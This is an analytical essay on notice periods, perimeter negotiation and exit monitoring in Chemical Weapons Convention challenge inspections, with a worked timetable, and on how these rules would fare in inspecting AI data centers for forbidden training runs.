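# Notice periods, transit times and perimeter rules in challenge inspections, and what they would mean for AI data centers

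## Why notice periods matter, and what changes when the site is a data center

A challenge inspection is an inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, requested by another party to a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, has the best-known version, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague would carry out. The nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provide for similar inspections under other names and with other timetables. These arrangements normally give the host some warning before inspectors enter, as a compromise between giving the host time to prepare and denying a guilty host time to remove evidence. Researchers now propose challenge inspections for AI data centers, where an operator can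 stop the suspicious activity within minutes, and it is far from clear that the same compromise would work there.

### Challenge and routine inspections

Article IX of the chemical treaty lets each party request an inspection of any facility or location on another party's territory or under its control (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The inspected state must provide access. The 41 states on the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of them decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The threshold counts all members, so an absent member in effect votes for the inspection, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries.

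No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Our knowledge of how the timetable would work therefore comes from the treaty text, trial inspections and other kinds of access requests.

Routine inspections, by contrast, are common. A state declares its relevant chemical plants, so both sides know where each site ends and what happens inside it when OPCW inspectors visit to check the declaration. According to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors first receive a briefing of at most three hours on the plant, its hazards and its confidentiality rules, and then have unimpeded access within the limits of their mandate and of any standing agreement about that facility.

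At an undeclared site, nobody has settled any of this beforehand. Tucker calls the challenge inspection a "safety net" beneath the routine system, meant to catch production in undeclared plants. The detailed rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* page. Under these rules, inspectors can wait much longer at an undeclared site than at most declared ones, although a violator would presumably choose an undeclared site.

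### Why states insist on notice

Some of the reasons for notice periods are practical and hard to dispute. Chemical plants are dangerous, and Part X obliges the inspected state to give the team a safety briefing before it goes in. Travel also takes time. Tucker reports that the OPCW has no aircraft of its own and regards commercial flights as the quickest and cheapest way to move a team. Part of any notice period therefore doesn't delay the inspectors, because they would spend those hours flying anyway.

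The more contentious reason for notice is that the inspected state needs time to protect its secrets. A suspected site may be a military base or a factory with valuable processes, and the suspicion may be wrong. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state may believe that the openness it needs to prove its compliance will make it less safe. The chemical treaty deals with this through managed access, which is entry on negotiated terms that let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. Part X lists measures such as removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computer systems and letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random when they cannot see all of them. These measures take staff and time. British officials who ran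 trial inspections of government sites concluded, according to Tucker, that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, but that careful preparation is essential. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gives chemical firms similar advice for inspections of declared plants, telling them to plan tour routes before the team arrives.

Sovereignty is another consideration, and in practice it mostly means domestic law. A government may have to find out who owns the site before it can let inspectors in. In the United States, Tucker explains, officials need a criminal warrant if the owner refuses entry, and a separate one for each owner if several refuse. The treaty requires the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access it can, but lets it take into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches.

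The notice that lets an honest host protect its secrets is just as useful to a dishonest one. Tucker's experts observed that a state violating the treaty at the suspected site knows exactly where the violation is and may have time to remove the evidence. Inspectors also can't tell from a cover over a machine whether it protects a trade secret or hides a violation. The treaty therefore requires the inspected state to show by some other means, such as lifting part of the cover, that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

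### The parts of access time

A violator cares about the access time, which is the total time from the inspected state's first warning to the inspectors' entry. The notice period stated in a treaty is usually only part of it.

| Part | Begins with | Ends with | What fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The first warning | The team's landing at the point of entry | The team packs and flies; the host prepares |
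| Arrival | The landing | Departure for the site | Handover of the mandate, checks on equipment |
| Transport | Departure | Arrival at the site's boundary | A journey that the host organizes |
| Perimeter negotiation | The first talks on the boundary | A final perimeter | Argument over where the boundary runs |
| Entry | Arrival at the final perimeter | The first inspector inside | Briefing, inspection plan, terms of managed access |

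The point of entry is the airport, port or border crossing where the team must enter the country, and several treaty clocks start there. The accuser asks for one boundary, the requested perimeter. The inspected state may offer a different one, the alternative perimeter, and whichever boundary ends up applying is the final perimeter. If the parts came strictly one after another, the access time would be their sum:

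access time = notice + arrival + transport + perimeter negotiation + entry

In practice the stages overlap. Under the chemical treaty, talks about the perimeter can begin at the airport and continue at the site, so adding up the maximum time for each stage overstates the total. Small formalities can still take hours. Tucker estimates that a host that insists on examining every piece of the team's equipment at the point of entry can spend four to six hours doing so.

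The notice periods in different treaties can't be compared directly, because they end at different events. A draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows 24 hours from the decision to inspect until inspectors get access. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a shorter minimum notice period, 12 hours, but it ends when the team lands. The host then has up to 108 more hours before it must let the team into an undeclared site.

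The other problem is that the accused state may learn of an inspection before it receives formal notice. A request under the chemical treaty goes to every member of the Executive Council, and Tucker's experts thought it unrealistic to expect the request to stay secret, since the accused state could hear of it from a member or notice the preparations. They advised the accuser to withhold the site's name and location for as long as possible, which the treaty permits. The draft AI treaty looks more vulnerable to early warning because its council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus before the 24 hours start.

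### Access time against evidence lifetime

Evidence lifetime is how long inspectors can still find a trace of a violation once the operator starts to remove it. A single violation leaves several traces with very different lifetimes. If T is the access time and L1, L2 and so on are the lifetimes of the separate traces, the inspection can reveal the violation only if

T < max(L1, L2, …, Ln)

or if something records or holds the evidence in the meantime. One durable trace is enough. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because inspectors must still look in the right place and have permission to look there. The test also assumes that the operator starts cleaning up at the first warning. One who cleans up every night as a matter of habit has a head start.

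An operator making a nerve agent in a steel reactor could respond to the first warning by draining the vessel, washing it and trucking the drums away. Suppose, with invented figures, that this takes ten hours, that traces remain detectable in the seals and pipework for 60 days, and that inspectors get in after five days. They would be too late to find the drums but could still find the residue, with 55 days to spare. Even after the agent itself has decayed, the compounds it breaks down into, called degradation products, can be traced back to it. OPCW inspectors study these breakdown pathways in a mandatory course. Part X gives them the right to take wipe, air, soil and effluent samples around the perimeter. It also lets the inspected state restrict the laboratory analysis to protect its secrets, but the restricted analysis it describes still tests for the banned chemicals or their degradation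 products.

The second half of the test, recording or holding, can be done in several established ways. Exit monitoring means recording, and in part inspecting, what leaves a site before and during an inspection. A freeze obligation is a duty to stop certain activity, or hold it unchanged, once someone has requested an inspection. A preservation obligation is a duty to keep records and data intact, always or from the request onward. Resident inspectors are stationed permanently at a site and need no notice to look at it.

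Sometimes inspectors can only ask the host to leave a site undisturbed until they arrive. The OPCW (2026) reported that it had postponed a visit to a Syrian military base in 2025 because nobody could guarantee the team's security. Before the visit took place in late January 2026, it advised the Syrian authorities to safeguard undeclared items at their original location, since some of them might count as chemical weapons. This was not a challenge inspection, and such advice works only if the host is willing to follow it.

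### A stopped job in a data center

No AI treaty with inspections exists as of December 2026. The United States and China agreed at their May 2026 summit to hold government talks about AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that summer that disputes over access and verification could trouble the talks before they had properly begun. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. The AI cases are therefore about how inspections could be designed, and the proposals draw heavily on the chemical weapons treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found challenge inspections in six of the eight proposals for international AI agreements it compared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI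 Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests modeling international search warrants on the chemical treaty's right to inspect at short notice, to guard against tip-offs.

Explaining what such inspectors would look for requires a few terms. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce the model. It takes place on a cluster, a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one computation. During the run, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which the run can resume after an interruption.

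Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, and one party asks for an inspection of a data center where it suspects such a run. On the first warning, the operator saves a checkpoint, stops the job, sends the checkpoint to another site, deletes the local copy and puts the chips to work on something lawful. The running job was the most direct evidence, and it is gone within minutes. Inspectors who arrive five days later find busy chips and nothing obviously wrong. After they leave, the operator resumes the run from the checkpoint. The operator has lost only about a week, whereas the chemical violator lost a batch and had to dispose of the drums.

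Even cutting the chemical treaty's timetable to a tenth would not make this inspection effective, because a violator could cut power to every chip in the facility as soon as notice arrived. Koopmanschap and Barten count the operator's ability to do this from a single point as an advantage of regulated data centers, because it makes a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort.

Finding the hardware doesn't prove much either. As Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, sarin has no civilian use, but one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The rules on managed access would also need rewriting. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to log off computers and cover them up, which is reasonable in a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental. In a data center, the computers are what inspectors come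 to examine, and the same clause would let the operator switch off or cover whatever evidence was left.

The harm from a notice period depends heavily on what the treaty forbids, though. If the violation is a secret large cluster, the evidence is the building, the chips and the cooling equipment, which nobody can remove in minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 top-end H100-type chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections among the ways to find hidden clusters. For that kind of violation, a notice period of a day or more may do little harm, at least at large sites. Notice is a harder problem when the violation is a forbidden job on a known cluster.

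There, inspectors have to rely on the second half of the test. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes chips that occasionally log a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights they are working on. A single entry from a forbidden run, on one chip, would be enough for inspectors to prove the violation, even if the run had ended weeks earlier. In the paper's worked example, each chip makes an entry once every ten days on average, and inspectors sample enough chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching any large forbidden run within 30 days. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the recorder on the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world, which a checkpoint sent over the network would cross. Either device would have to be running before the accusation, and the operator must not be able to erase its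 records.

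## The Chemical Weapons Convention timetable, from notice to entry

Part X of the Verification Annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the timetable for a challenge inspection. For an undeclared site, the inspected state receives notice of the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry. It must bring the team to the site's boundary within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside within 108 hours of arrival. A state that uses all of this time can keep inspectors out for at least 120 hours, or five days, after receiving notice.

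### Before the team lands

Before making a formal request, the accuser may ask the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, whether a team could leave at once. It doesn't have to name a country or a site at this stage. The formal request must give the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation, the information behind the suspicion, and the name of the observer the accuser wants to send. The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request.

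The accuser has to supply the site's location only in time for the Director-General to pass it on to the inspected state 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says this is meant to reduce the chance that the inspected state finds out early which site is under suspicion.

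When the location comes, it should be precise, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible (a second of latitude is about 31 meters). If possible, the accuser should also provide a map and a diagram of the requested perimeter. In the fictional case that Tucker's experts worked through, the notice included neither, and the host saw the requested perimeter only after the first inspectors had landed.

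The host gets at least 12 hours' notice, and more if the inspectors' plane is late. In the same fictional case, the Director-General planned for 12 hours and 20 minutes, but the flight landed 40 minutes late, so the host had 13 hours.

### From the point of entry to the site

Once the team lands, the host has up to 24 hours to accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative. Talks at the point of entry must end within the same 24 hours, so a host that proposes an alternative at the last minute leaves no time to discuss it there.

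By hour 36 the host must bring the team to the agreed perimeter or, if the two sides haven't agreed on one, to the alternative perimeter. For a remote site, the host may set off with the team as early as hour 12, which allows up to 24 hours of travel. The team therefore gets at least 12 hours at the point of entry to rest and check its equipment, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. On arrival, inspectors may use their own location-finding equipment and landmarks on a map to confirm that they are at the right place.

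If the perimeter is still in dispute, talks can continue at the site for up to 72 hours after the team arrives. If there is no agreement by then, the alternative perimeter becomes final.

The limit for entry is 108 hours, the sum of 36 and 72. It is easy to mistake this for the time allowed for reaching the perimeter, probably because the exact course of the final perimeter can remain undecided until hour 108.

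The difference matters to a violator. With the minimum notice, the host has at most 48 hours in which no inspector needs to be near the site, and it must itself log departing vehicles for part of that time. Inspectors then spend up to 72 hours outside the boundary, where they can watch what leaves and take samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide.

The perimeter talks and the wait for entry can both last until hour 108, so a host that argues about the boundary until then must give the safety briefing and negotiate the terms of access during the same period. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, if the alternative perimeter is larger than the requested one, the host must also open the area between the two early enough for inspectors to get inside the requested perimeter by hour 108.

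### A worked example

Suppose the Director-General names an undeclared site at 06:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027. The team lands exactly 12 hours later. The host rejects the requested perimeter and uses every hour available. All times are local.

| Date and time | Hours since notice | Hours since landing | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March, 06:00 | 0 | – | The host learns the location |
| Mon 1 March, 18:00 | 12 | 0 | The team lands |
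| Tue 2 March, 06:00 | 24 | 12 | The host starts logging departing vehicles |
| Tue 2 March, 18:00 | 36 | 24 | The host proposes an alternative perimeter |
| Wed 3 March, 06:00 | 48 | 36 | The team reaches the alternative perimeter |
| Sat 6 March, 06:00 | 120 | 108 | The alternative perimeter becomes final and the team enters |
| Tue 9 March, 18:00 | 204 | 192 | The inspection ends |

After waiting five days, the inspectors have at most 84 hours, or three and a half days, from access to departure, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. Briefings before and after don't count toward the 84 hours, so the inspection could end a little later than the table shows.

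Sampling shortens the useful time further. Tucker's experts estimated that inspectors should collect samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends if they want results before they leave. The team in the example therefore has until Sunday evening, 36 hours after entry, to work out where to sample.

A host can take nearly as long even when the two sides barely dispute the perimeter. In Tucker's fictional case, a state called D.I.R.E. learned the location at 04:00 on 2 July 2002, and an advance team landed at 17:00. At 09:00 the next morning D.I.R.E. proposed an alternative perimeter. An hour later the OPCW accepted it but moved the line from the western to the eastern bank of a river. D.I.R.E. then refused to leave the airport until the other inspectors had landed and it had examined their equipment. It agreed to the OPCW's change at 21:00, four hours after the treaty's limit for talks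 at the point of entry. A five-hour bus ride brought the team to the site at 02:00 on 4 July, 33 hours after the landing and within the 36-hour limit.

By 05:00 the briefing was over and the two sides had nothing left to settle about the perimeter. D.I.R.E. announced that the inspection would begin 108 hours after the landing, so the team waited outside for three more days. It entered at 05:00 on 7 July, 121 hours after the notice. The members of the Executive Council had received the original request, which named the country but not the site, at 07:45 on 1 July. If one of them had told D.I.R.E. immediately, it would have had 141 hours' warning before the team entered.

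The treaty may not have entitled D.I.R.E. to those three days. It requires access "as soon as possible, but in any case not later than 108 hours" after arrival. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considers the 108 hours an absolute right, which is somewhat controversial. The wording seems to count against the Department, because "as soon as possible" would have no effect if a host could always wait until the end. Inspectors can't force their way in, but they can record the delay, since their report has to assess how much access and cooperation they received. Anyone planning an inspection should assume that an unwilling host will take the full 108 hours.

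### How the perimeter is drawn

The accuser draws the first perimeter line, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building or other structure and must not cut through an existing security fence. If the accuser wants to include a fenced area, the line must run at least 10 meters outside that fence. The accuser may also draw a smaller perimeter wholly inside a large fenced site. Tucker explains that if a site consists of several separate areas, one continuous line must still go around all of them. If the line breaks any of these rules, perhaps because the accuser lacked information, the inspection team redraws it.

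The 10-meter rule protects buildings. The host must give inspectors access to the area inside the requested perimeter, but it can refuse to open particular buildings there, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site points out that without the rule, an accuser could draw the perimeter along a building's outer walls, and access within the perimeter would mean access to the building.

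Under paragraph 17 of Part X, the alternative perimeter must enclose the whole of the requested one, so the host can make the site larger but not smaller. Greengarden (2020) overlooks this rule in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which imagines an inspection in April 2018 of the Barzah research center near Damascus, a complex of three buildings. He expects that the United States would have asked for a perimeter around all three and that Syria would have offered a much narrower one. The rule would have prohibited the narrower perimeter, though Syria could still have tried to keep inspectors out of a building inside the requested one.

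The alternative should also stay close to the requested perimeter. The host should aim to meet at least two of three criteria:

- its area is not significantly greater;
- it runs a short, uniform distance from the requested perimeter;
- at least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

The treaty sets no numerical limits for "significantly" or "short", and a host can meet just two of the three criteria, which leaves it plenty of room to enlarge the perimeter. Suppose the requested perimeter is a square with 400-meter sides, and the host moves each side out by 100 meters. The distance is uniform and arguably short, and on open ground inspectors can see the old line from the new one. The proposal therefore meets two criteria, even though the site has grown from 16 hectares to 36 and the boundary that inspectors have to watch has grown from 1.6 kilometers to 2.4.

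The host "shall" enclose the requested perimeter but only "should" stay close to it, so just the first duty is binding. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site concludes that the host may in the end draw its perimeter wherever it wishes, provided that the requested perimeter is inside. If talks fail, the host's perimeter becomes final, so the host doesn't have to concede anything in them.

A larger perimeter has limited benefit for the host, though, because the deadline for entry applies to the requested perimeter whichever perimeter becomes final. In the meantime, the larger perimeter keeps inspectors farther from the buildings they suspect. Tucker's experts also warned that it gives a violator more places to hide whatever it removes from those buildings. Inspectors who don't know which buildings matter would then have far more ground to search in the same 84 hours.

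An honest host may also want a larger perimeter. D.I.R.E.'s version ran along a highway, a railroad and a river, so part of the strip where inspectors work was on public land. In the United States, that could spare the government an argument with neighboring landowners about searches of their property.

Greengarden suggests that inspectors bring several prepared perimeters and let the host choose, since the treaty does not limit how many an accuser may request. This could save some hours if the host wants an agreement, but a host that wants the delay can reject them all and wait for the default.

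### Declared sites

Most declared sites have a much shorter timetable because their boundary is already on file. If the requested perimeter matches the declared one or lies inside it, the declared perimeter becomes final without negotiation, unless the host agrees to a smaller one. The host must get the team to the site within 24 hours of landing. The briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take at most three hours together, so the inspectors enter within 27 hours of landing, or 39 hours after notice if the host gets only the minimum. In the example above, they would have been inside by 21:00 on Tuesday, 81 hours earlier than at the undeclared site.

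According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the timetable was meant to give an accused plant no more warning than a routine inspection would. Routine inspections allow 39 hours from notice to entry at facilities that made or are destroying chemical weapons, 51 hours at weapons stores, and 123 hours at plants handling chemicals on Schedule 3, the treaty's list of toxic chemicals with large commercial uses. By that standard, the 120 hours at an undeclared site are not extraordinary. Unlike a routine inspection, which checks a declaration, a challenge inspection follows an accusation.

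The short timetable applies to only some of the places that states must declare. It covers a declared plant but not the rest of the industrial site around it. It also excludes "other chemical production facilities", a category of ordinary chemical works that states must declare too. If the accuser asks for a perimeter that reaches well beyond the declared one, the rules for undeclared sites determine the final perimeter.

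An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would allow up to 39 hours between notice and entry at a registered data center and up to 120 at an unregistered one. The shorter wait would do little to help inspectors catch a forbidden training run on a registered cluster, because the operator can stop the run within minutes. Even the 12 hours before inspectors land would be far too long, and cooperation at the site would not shorten them.

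### Protecting secrets or cleaning up

The negotiators intended challenge inspections to be a compromise. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by the chairman of the negotiating committee, describes them as reconciling maximum assurance against violations, the inspected state's sovereign rights and the prevention of abuse.

In five days, an honest host may have to identify the site's owner, protect secrets and find a suitable map. Tucker's experts thought these tasks could take considerable time. At an undeclared site, the host may have to start them from nothing.

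The treaty's rules for another type of site help in judging whether 108 hours are necessary. States must declare facilities, such as laboratories, that they have used to develop chemical weapons, but these are not subject to routine inspections. As at an undeclared site, no area is guaranteed to be open, and the two sides must negotiate managed access. The treaty allows 12 hours for this after the team reaches the perimeter, compared with up to 72 hours at an undeclared site.

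A weapons laboratory clearly falls under the treaty, while an undeclared site may turn out to be a factory or an air base with different kinds of secrets, and its boundary may still be in dispute. Still, the comparison suggests that protecting secrets does not by itself require 72 hours. If the 72 hours were cut to 12, inspectors would enter an undeclared site 60 hours after the notice, half the present maximum.

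The 48 hours before inspectors must reach the boundary are easier to justify than the 72 hours of negotiation that follow, because the host needs time to identify the site's owner and bring the team there. They are also the most useful hours for a violator, who can truck drums away before any inspector arrives. During the negotiation, removing anything large is riskier, but staff can still wash equipment and destroy papers inside the buildings. Shortening the negotiation would therefore help most with evidence that takes days to clean up, and hardly at all with anything a violator can truck away on the first day.

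Inspectors can't learn much from the delay itself either, because guilty and innocent hosts who don't cooperate look the same from outside the perimeter. Greengarden, drawing on a 2011 OPCW exercise, describes two kinds of uncooperative host: one that is guilty and stalling, and one that has done nothing wrong but is so offended by the accusation that it makes every negotiation difficult.

An innocent host has a reason to open up early. The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, a quarterly on chemical disarmament, reported that inspectors in British practice inspections usually became more suspicious when they had to fight for access at every step, particularly if the building they finally entered was empty. Early access could therefore count in a host's favor at a chemical plant, where a guilty host would probably want the extra days. It would prove much less at a data center, because a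 guilty operator could be ready for inspectors the same afternoon.

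## Watching the exits of a chemical site before inspectors get in

The Chemical Weapons Convention partly makes up for the long wait by requiring a record of what leaves the site in the meantime. The host starts the record, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. The rules are in paragraphs 23 to 31 and 35 to 37 of Part X, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They require no record for at least the first 24 hours after the notice, and they apply mainly to vehicles, which suits a chemical plant much better than a data center.

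### The host's own log

No later than 12 hours after the team lands, the host must start collecting information on all land, air and water vehicles leaving through any exit from the requested perimeter. The host can keep traffic logs, take photographs, record video or use chemical detection equipment that the inspectors supply. It can also let one or more inspectors go ahead to the site and keep the record themselves. When the rest of the team arrives, the host must hand over the information it has collected.

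Watching the exits is meant to record, and possibly discourage, attempts to drive evidence away before inspectors arrive, according to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The commentary refers particularly to sites that the government may not control, such as private chemical plants. A government that suspects one of its own companies has good reason to keep an honest log. In the United States, federal officials would keep the log and the State Department would decide when to tell the plant about the inspection, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In principle, officials could be watching the gates before the plant knew about the inspection.

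These measures don't help if the government is behind the violation, because the government itself supplies the first exit records. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

Even an honest log contains little information, because the host only has to watch the traffic, not stop or search it. The US commentary says this avoids a conflict with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches. The log can show that a tanker left at nine, but not what was in it. Detection equipment supplied by the inspectors would reveal more and make false claims harder, but the host doesn't have to use it.

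The host may also film the gates with its own cameras. Tucker reports that in 2002 the OPCW kept digital cameras off the list of equipment approved for its own inspectors because electronic images were too easy to manipulate.

### A day without a record

The table shows who has to record departing vehicles if the host receives the minimum notice and uses all the time the treaty allows. The gap at the start is the 12 hours' minimum notice plus the 12 hours the host has to start recording after the inspectors land.

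| Who must record | Undeclared site, hours since notice | Most declared sites, hours since notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 to 24 | 0 to 24 |
| The host | 24 to 48 | 24 to 36 |
| The inspectors, from outside | 48 to 120 | 36 to 39 |

The day when nobody records exits makes up a fifth of the wait at an undeclared site and more than 60 percent at a declared one. The shorter timetable for declared sites therefore mostly removes hours when somebody would have been watching the exits.

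A late flight makes the gap longer, because the host's deadline to start logging depends on when the inspectors land. In Tucker's fictional D.I.R.E. case, the team landed 13 hours after the notice, so D.I.R.E. didn't have to log anything until hour 25. The inspectors reached the site at hour 46. For the 21 hours in between, they would have had to rely entirely on D.I.R.E.'s own logs and videotapes.

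A day is enough time for a violator to truck evidence away. The nerve agent producer in the earlier example, who needed ten hours to clean up, would finish 14 hours before the log had to start, so even an accurate log would show nothing unusual. The violator can also plan for this, since the treaty fixes the log's latest start time in advance.

The host probably doesn't need all of this time. Officials may have to travel to a remote site before they can set up cameras, but a local police officer can write down license plates until they arrive. The 12 hours after the inspectors land are especially generous, because by then the host has known the location for 12 hours.

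A host that wants to be believed can let inspectors start watching early. Tucker's experts suggested that a cooperative host would let some of the first inspectors take up positions at the requested perimeter before their colleagues landed. They also recommended that the OPCW send an advance team with enough people to watch every entrance, plus one extra person. But the host can refuse and keep the advance team at the airport. Even if it agrees, the inspectors can't watch the site during the 12 hours before they land.

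### Inspectors at the gates

The inspectors take over the exit watch as soon as they reach the alternative or final perimeter, whichever comes first. Part X calls this "securing the site", although they have no power to close it. They may identify the vehicle exits, keep traffic logs, and photograph and film whatever drives out. They may also go to any other part of the perimeter, with an escort, to check that nothing is leaving there. They need the host's agreement for additional measures, such as sensors, random selection or sample analysis. They must do all of this within a strip at most 50 meters wide outside the perimeter.

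In the D.I.R.E. case, the site had three road gates and a rail gate. The host proposed to drive inspectors to each gate and collect that gate's logs and tapes on arrival. Only two of the road gates needed watching around the clock, because the third and the rail gate stayed sealed except when someone needed them. The inspectors set up another post on a highway bridge, from which they could see the fence along the river. With pairs of inspectors working eight-hour shifts, the two busy gates alone would occupy 12 of the team's 30 members.

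The inspectors may also look inside departing vehicles, but only under managed access. If the host doesn't allow full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. The treaty gives inspectors a right to inspect "vehicular traffic" rather than "vehicles". According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, American negotiators insisted on this wording so that inspectors would have no right to inspect every vehicle.

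Inspectors might not manage to check every vehicle that leaves. Tucker describes a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant in which dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift. The inspectors couldn't check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. That was probably the right choice at a chemical plant, where the most important thing to stop is a large quantity of a banned chemical.

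Inspectors can take air, soil and other samples and use monitoring instruments in the same strip, but directional instruments must point toward the site. These rights last until the inspection ends. At declared sites, the host may choose to run the strip inside the perimeter instead, or on both sides of it.

Sampling could catch some of what watching vehicles misses. A violator who washes out a reactor has to dispose of the dirty water, and if it drains off the site, it may leave traces that inspectors can sample. If the host enlarges the perimeter, detection becomes harder because any vapor that reaches the inspectors will usually be weaker.

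### What inspectors may not search

Part X exempts everyone entering or leaving the site, all vehicles entering, and personal passenger vehicles leaving. Under the US commentary, "personal passenger vehicles" include small trucks and recreational vehicles owned by individuals, but not government, military or commercial vehicles.

Personal vehicles, such as employees' cars, are exempt from inspection but must still be logged. The log doesn't have to include people who leave on foot, even if they are carrying bags.

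Monitoring also must not "unreasonably hamper or delay the normal operation of the facility". This limits searches at a busy plant. The fictional D.I.R.E. site had about 600 workers and ran two shifts a day in its production areas. If 300 of them drove home through one gate and each search took two minutes, the last driver would leave after ten hours.

The exemptions leave gaps, though. Tucker's experts pointed out that a site could remove incriminating documents in personal cars. Under the US interpretation, inspectors also couldn't search an employee's own pickup truck, which can hold several drums. The truck would still appear in the log and in photographs, and a convoy of loaded pickups would be conspicuous. Moving a large stock of nerve agent or a steel reactor would require commercial trucks, which the inspection team may inspect.

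The exemption for incoming traffic could also help a violator. After driving the suspicious equipment away on the first day, the host could bring in ordinary equipment to fill the empty space, and inspectors at the gate would have no right to look at it.

### The same watch at a data center

Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules word for word. The table shows what inspectors at a data center's gates could then do about things an operator might want to get rid of.

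| Evidence | Would the vehicle log show it? | Could inspectors search for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server racks on a commercial truck | The truck, though not its contents | Yes, under managed access |
| A storage drive in a company van | Only the van | Yes, under managed access |
| A few chips in an employee's car | Only the car | No |
| A drive in a pedestrian's pocket | No | No |
| A checkpoint sent over a fiber link | No | No |
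| Records deleted inside the building | No | No |

Watching the exits works best for racks, which are bulky and hard to move without a truck. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as a precedent the 1987 INF treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the trucks or the factories, which was still useful because missiles are large. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate permanent joint monitoring of data center entrances as highly feasible within two years. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them.

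A watch that starts only after an accusation would still miss any truck that left on the first day. This matters less if the data center is registered and inspectors have a list of its chips. Once inside, they can count the chips and check each one's unique identifier, as Scher and Thiergart propose for physical inspections. They would then notice a missing rack even if nobody saw the truck, as well as substitute chips brought in through the unsearched entrance. At an unregistered site, inspectors would have no such list and would depend much more on the exit log.

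Drives are harder to check. Data centers replace failed drives routinely, so one in a company van is not suspicious in itself. Inspectors would have to read it to find out whether it holds model weights, and the host could object that it contains customers' data. The host would then have to address the suspicion in some other way, which is hard to do convincingly if the drive is encrypted. Inspectors would also need expertise in forensic computing, and Tucker noted in 2002 that the OPCW did not recruit experts in that field. An operator could avoid the dispute by asking an employee to carry the drive home.

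The operator wouldn't need a drive if the site had a fast enough network connection. Inspectors could stop a checkpoint from leaving over the network by disconnecting the data center, but that would also cut off its customers, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against hampering normal operation. Recording the traffic would be less disruptive, but Part X doesn't give inspectors the right to do it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that joint monitoring of network traffic may be desirable in addition to watching the entrances. They also think it may be much easier to verify that a site can prevent theft of chips than theft of model weights.

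Soil and air samples have no obvious equivalent at a data center, because a training run leaves no residue outside the building. The closest substitutes are probably measurements of power use, heat and network bandwidth, which, according to the draft AI treaty's notes, give some clues about what a data center is doing. By the time inspectors reached the perimeter, though, they would be measuring whatever lawful job had replaced the forbidden one. If the new job used the chips as heavily, the building would draw about as much power and give off about as much heat. A sudden dip at the moment of notice might be revealing, but only if someone had been measuring beforehand.

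Cameras already running inside the building when the notice arrived would avoid the gap at the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using cameras to make sure nobody tampers with AI chips or diverts them, and notes that security cameras are already standard in data centers. They could show somebody unplugging a rack or pulling out a drive, but not which model the chips were training or that the operator had just deleted a copy of it.

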